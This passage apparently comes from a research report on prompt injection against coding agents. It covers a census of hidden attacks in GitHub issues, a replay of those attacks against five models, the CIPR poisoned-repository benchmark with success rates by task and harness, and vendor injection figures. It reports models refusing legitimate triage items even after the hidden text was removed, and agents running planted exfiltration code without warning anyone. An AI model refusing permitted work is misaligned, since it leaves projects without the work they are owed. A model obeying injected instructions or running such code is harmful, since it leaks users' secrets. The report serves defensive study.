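The researchers found far fewer attacks in README files, which a project's own maintainers write. Among the two million most-starred projects, four had a README containing an attack on visitors' agents, and two of those were renamed copies of the other two. The researchers found none in 250,000 newly created projects. Of the 107 projects whose README had hidden text for agents, only one used invisible Unicode characters, the trick behind the Rules File Backdoor. The census didn't cover rule files, though, so it can't show how common the trick is in those files.

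### What one in 3.3 million means for a single project

The 43 attacks amount to one in every 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments. At that rate, a project with 10,000 new items a year would receive an average of 0.003 attacks a year (10,000 ÷ 3,300,000), or one every 330 years.

Gemini CLI received four attacks between 7 March and 19 August 2026. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and the first and last attacks are about 7,300 numbers apart. The attack rate was therefore about one in 1,800 issues and pull requests, well over a thousand times the average. Selecting a project because it was attacked exaggerates its risk, but no reasonable correction would bring this rate close to the average.

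The average is misleading because attackers don't choose projects at random. Most of the 142.7 million items probably belong to projects where an attacker has little to gain, because no agent reads strangers' text or the agent holds no valuable secrets. Outsiders posted 30 of the 43 attacks, and 19 of those 30 were in projects run by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. These companies were among the first to use agents to sort issues, and they did so publicly, so an attacker can read how the agent works before writing to it.

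A maintainer can better estimate how many attacks to expect by asking whether strangers can start the project's agent, what the agent can access and how well known the project is. A famous project should plan for several attempts a year if strangers can start its agent and the agent can access something valuable. A small project whose agent never reads public issues can expect almost no attempts of this kind.

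### What the census can't see

All these counts are minimums, because the census left out several places where attackers can put instructions:

- **Visible text.** The issue title in Clinejection and the fake sales request in GitLost were both in plain sight, so this method would have missed them.
- **Files.** Apart from READMEs, the study didn't examine source code, instruction files or packages. It also left out the descriptions that accompany commits.
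- **Private projects.** A company's internal issues can also contain text from outsiders, for example when staff copy in a customer's email.
- **Most comments.** Comments came only from GH Archive, which in August 2026 held about 2% of the issues that the researchers' own collection recorded. They found no attacks in comments, but with such a small sample that means little.
- **Pull requests before June 2026.** The archive has no pull-request descriptions after 9 October 2025, which leaves a gap of nearly eight months.

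The language models that screened the hidden text may have missed attacks too, since the manual review covered only what they had flagged. The census counts only attempts, so it doesn't show whether any project's agent followed the hidden instructions.

### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo gave all 43 attacks to five models to estimate how many could have worked. Each model acted as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted, and its simulated tools recorded its requests without carrying them out.

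GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, complied with 8 of the 43 attacks (19%): 4 of the 8 attempts to control a verdict and 4 of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. GPT-5.6 Terra and the 5.5 versions of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus complied with none. Luna's result matters because reading every new issue is the kind of job where a project would want to save money by using a small model.

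In resisting the attacks, the models also left legitimate work undone. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, and Sonnet 5.5 for 16. An attacker who only wanted to stop a project's agent from sorting issues might therefore succeed. Some of these refusals weren't caused by the hidden text, since Opus still refused six items and Sonnet four after the researchers had removed it.

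No model complied once the researchers removed the HTML comments. This was almost certain in advance, because the comments contained the attacker's request and the researchers counted an action as compliance only if the model didn't also take it without the hidden text. The result supports removing hidden comments before an agent reads an issue, but it doesn't show that this would stop an attacker who switched to visible text. Removing every hidden comment would also break projects that use them to coordinate their own agents, so the researchers recommend removing only those written by outsiders.

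The replay may understate the danger because each model gave only one response, so the researchers could judge a multi-step attack only by its first step. Projects may also run older models than those tested. On the other hand, a real project's harness might block a request that the simulated tools accepted.

### CIPR: ordinary tasks in poisoned projects

The census covers text that tries to persuade a model. An attacker can also put malicious code in a project and wait for an agent to run it. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, measured how often this works with a benchmark called CIPR, short for Coding In Poisoned Repos. (Another team, also led by a researcher named Zhu, built HarnessSecurity-Bench.)

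The researchers added code to 20 real open-source projects in Python, JavaScript, C and Java that would send a file from the test machine to a server they controlled. They put the code in a configuration file for set-up tasks and in a test file for the other tasks. They counted an attack as successful only if the file's contents reached the server. A language model judged whether the agent had warned the user. On a sample of 192 runs, the model reported the same number of warnings as human reviewers but disagreed with them about six runs.

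In the main experiment, Codex with GPT-5.4 did four kinds of task in each project. The team also varied the wording of the request, the extra guidance the agent received and how they hid the code, for a total of 1,920 runs.

| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Set up the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

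The agent checked configuration files much more carefully than test files. In one project, it noticed a strange installation step during setup and warned the user before running anything. When asked to run the same project's tests, it read the file containing the malicious code and ran it without comment. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent treats configuration as something to check and tests as something to run. The results fit this explanation, but the malicious code was in a different file for each task, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the task from that of the file.

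The rates for bug fixes and features are low mainly because the agent read and ran less of the project in those tasks, and so never executed the malicious test. They don't mean that the agent was being careful, since it hardly ever gave a warning.

The wording of the request made a smaller difference. Very short, vague requests reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 20.5%, apparently for the same reason. In one example, the agent given a clear request ran six test commands and reached the malicious code, while the agent given a terse request ran two and stopped before reaching it. Vague requests are a poor security measure because they make the agent safer only by making it do less work.

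### Why security rules didn't prevent the attacks

In a third of the runs, the researchers gave the agent security rules on top of ordinary productivity guidance. The rules included a ban on executing unverified code and a requirement to ask before making network requests. The warning rate rose from 10.1% with the productivity guidance alone to 14.8% with the rules added. The attack success rate fell only from 25.5% to 22.3%, which could be due to chance.

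Warnings often came too late to prevent the theft, because the agent recognised the malicious code only while it was running or afterwards, for instance when it read the output. By then the file had already been stolen. The rules were also only text in the model's input, and the harness didn't make the agent wait for an answer before continuing. Preventing the theft would require software outside the model to block the connection or hold the command until somebody had dealt with the warning.

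The rules may have helped more with set-up tasks, where the attack success rate fell from about 26% to 19% and warnings rose from 31% to 43%. Each figure comes from only about 160 runs, so these changes could also be due to chance, but it makes sense that telling an agent to be suspicious works best where it already inspects the files.

### Other agents and models

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in the open-source agent OpenCode, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. The table shows attack success rates without extra guidance, so its figures for GPT-5.4 in Codex differ slightly from those above.

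| Task | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 44.7% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| Set up the project | 29.6% | 23.8% | 12.2% | 7.6% |
| Add a feature | 11.9% | 15.6% | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| Fix a bug | 4.4% | 10.6% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

Running the tests was the riskiest task for all four, though only barely for OpenCode. Attacks succeeded about as often against GPT-5.5 as against the older GPT-5.4. The harness mattered much more than the model version: when running tests, the same model was successfully attacked over three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. AIShellJack found a similar gap between Cursor and Copilot in 2025.

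Unfinished work may explain some of the difference, so these results don't show that OpenCode and Claude Code are safer. An agent that fails to start a project's tests can't trigger malicious code inside them. In these runs, Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 36.8% of its tasks and OpenCode completed 20.6%, while the results list none of Claude Code's 610 runs as a success. The zero may be a recording fault, and elsewhere the paper gives a much higher completion rate for the same Codex runs.

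### What vendors measure

Vendors publish much lower figures in *system cards*, the reports on a model's abilities and safety tests published with its release. The card for Claude Fable 5, released in June, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive prompt injection in coding, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 (cited in Digital Applied, 2026). The testers allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic placed the underlying model between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in its coding safety tests.

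These figures are a few months old. Anthropic's later cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also cover resistance to prompt injection, as does the November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

How often attacks succeed depends heavily on what the agent is doing, and also on how the attack reaches it. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards lowered that to 57.1%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 seldom failed to resist attacks made directly through the chat,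 but failed more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they reach a coding agent.

### How a small chance becomes a large one

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.41%, that chance is about 4% after 10 attempts, 34% after 100 and 56% after 200.

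Readers therefore need to know what a published rate counts. Digital Applied doesn't specify whether 0.41% is the share of single attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts did. An attacker who made 200 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once if the rate is per attempt, but only a 0.41% chance if it is per scenario.

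Real attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios resist everything an attacker tries while others give way early. Where testers have published both kinds of figure, success has grown more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for one such model, and the results for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 follow the same pattern:

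| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong prompt injections | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong prompt injections | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.7, prompt-injection benchmark | 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 10% |

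The growth is still steep. For Opus 4.7, 100 attempts raised the attacker's chance at least fiftyfold.

A maintainer would notice and block an account that posted 200 strange issues, but an attacker can test different wordings on a copy of a public project's workflow and post only the one that works. Aikido and Khan similarly tested their attacks on copies. The success rate after many attempts is therefore a better guide to a determined attacker than the rate for one attempt, even if the project only receives a single issue.

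Combining the census with the replay gives a rough estimate of the risk to a project. Suppose its agent uses a small model that obeys 19% of attacks. At the average rate of 0.003 attacks a year, the chance of a successful attack is about 1 in 1,800 a year. If the project receives four attacks, as Gemini CLI did in under six months, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.81⁴, or about 57%. Neither number is a forecast, since the replay used simulated tools and Google may run a stronger model. But the risk from the same agent could vary greatly between projects, depending on how often they are attacked.

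### Why the figures differ so much

The published success rates run from 0% to over 80%, mainly because the studies test different routes to the agent.

Attacks succeed least often when the model can recognise that the text comes from a stranger, as with an issue or a web page. No such attack succeeded against the larger models in the census replay. Attacks succeed more often when the harness presents the attacker's text as trusted guidance, as AIShellJack found with rule files and GitInject with instruction files.

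In CIPR, the user asked the agent to run tests that contained the attack, so the attack could work without deceiving the model. A developer who ran the tests by hand would have triggered the same code, so a rate of 45.5% doesn't mean that the agent was easier to fool than a person. Zhu and colleagues didn't test human developers for comparison.

An agent can therefore remain easy to attack through a project's own code even if a vendor's claim that prompt injection almost never works is true. Anyone choosing protection for an agent that reads public issues should check the injection figures for the exact model they plan to use. CIPR is more relevant for people who open unfamiliar projects, and they should assume that malicious code will sometimes run.

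### How much does isolation help?

Neither the census nor CIPR measures this. CIPR let the agents do everything without approval and left other permission modes to future work. All its runs were in containers, which protected the researchers' machines, but the attacks still succeeded because the containers could connect to the server that collected the stolen file. Codex's default sandbox blocks network access for commands, so it would probably have stopped this theft.

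HarnessSecurity-Bench comes closest to measuring how much isolation limits the damage. In its tests, blocking the network stopped nearly all the effects of malicious installation and validation steps. CapScope and GitInject measured what happens when an agent has fewer permissions, tools or stored tokens. All three recorded whether an attack achieved its goal, but not how much an attacker could still take or damage after getting code to run.

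A virtual machine or a separate network is supposed to reduce that second quantity. Researchers could measure it by running CIPR's poisoned projects on an ordinary laptop, in a built-in sandbox and in a virtual machine, with dummy keys and a few dummy servers in each. They would then count the keys that reached the attacker, the servers that the malicious code could contact and the changes that remained after the session. The attack might succeed equally often on the laptop and in the virtual machine, but expose every key on the laptop and only a single short-lived token in the virtual machine.
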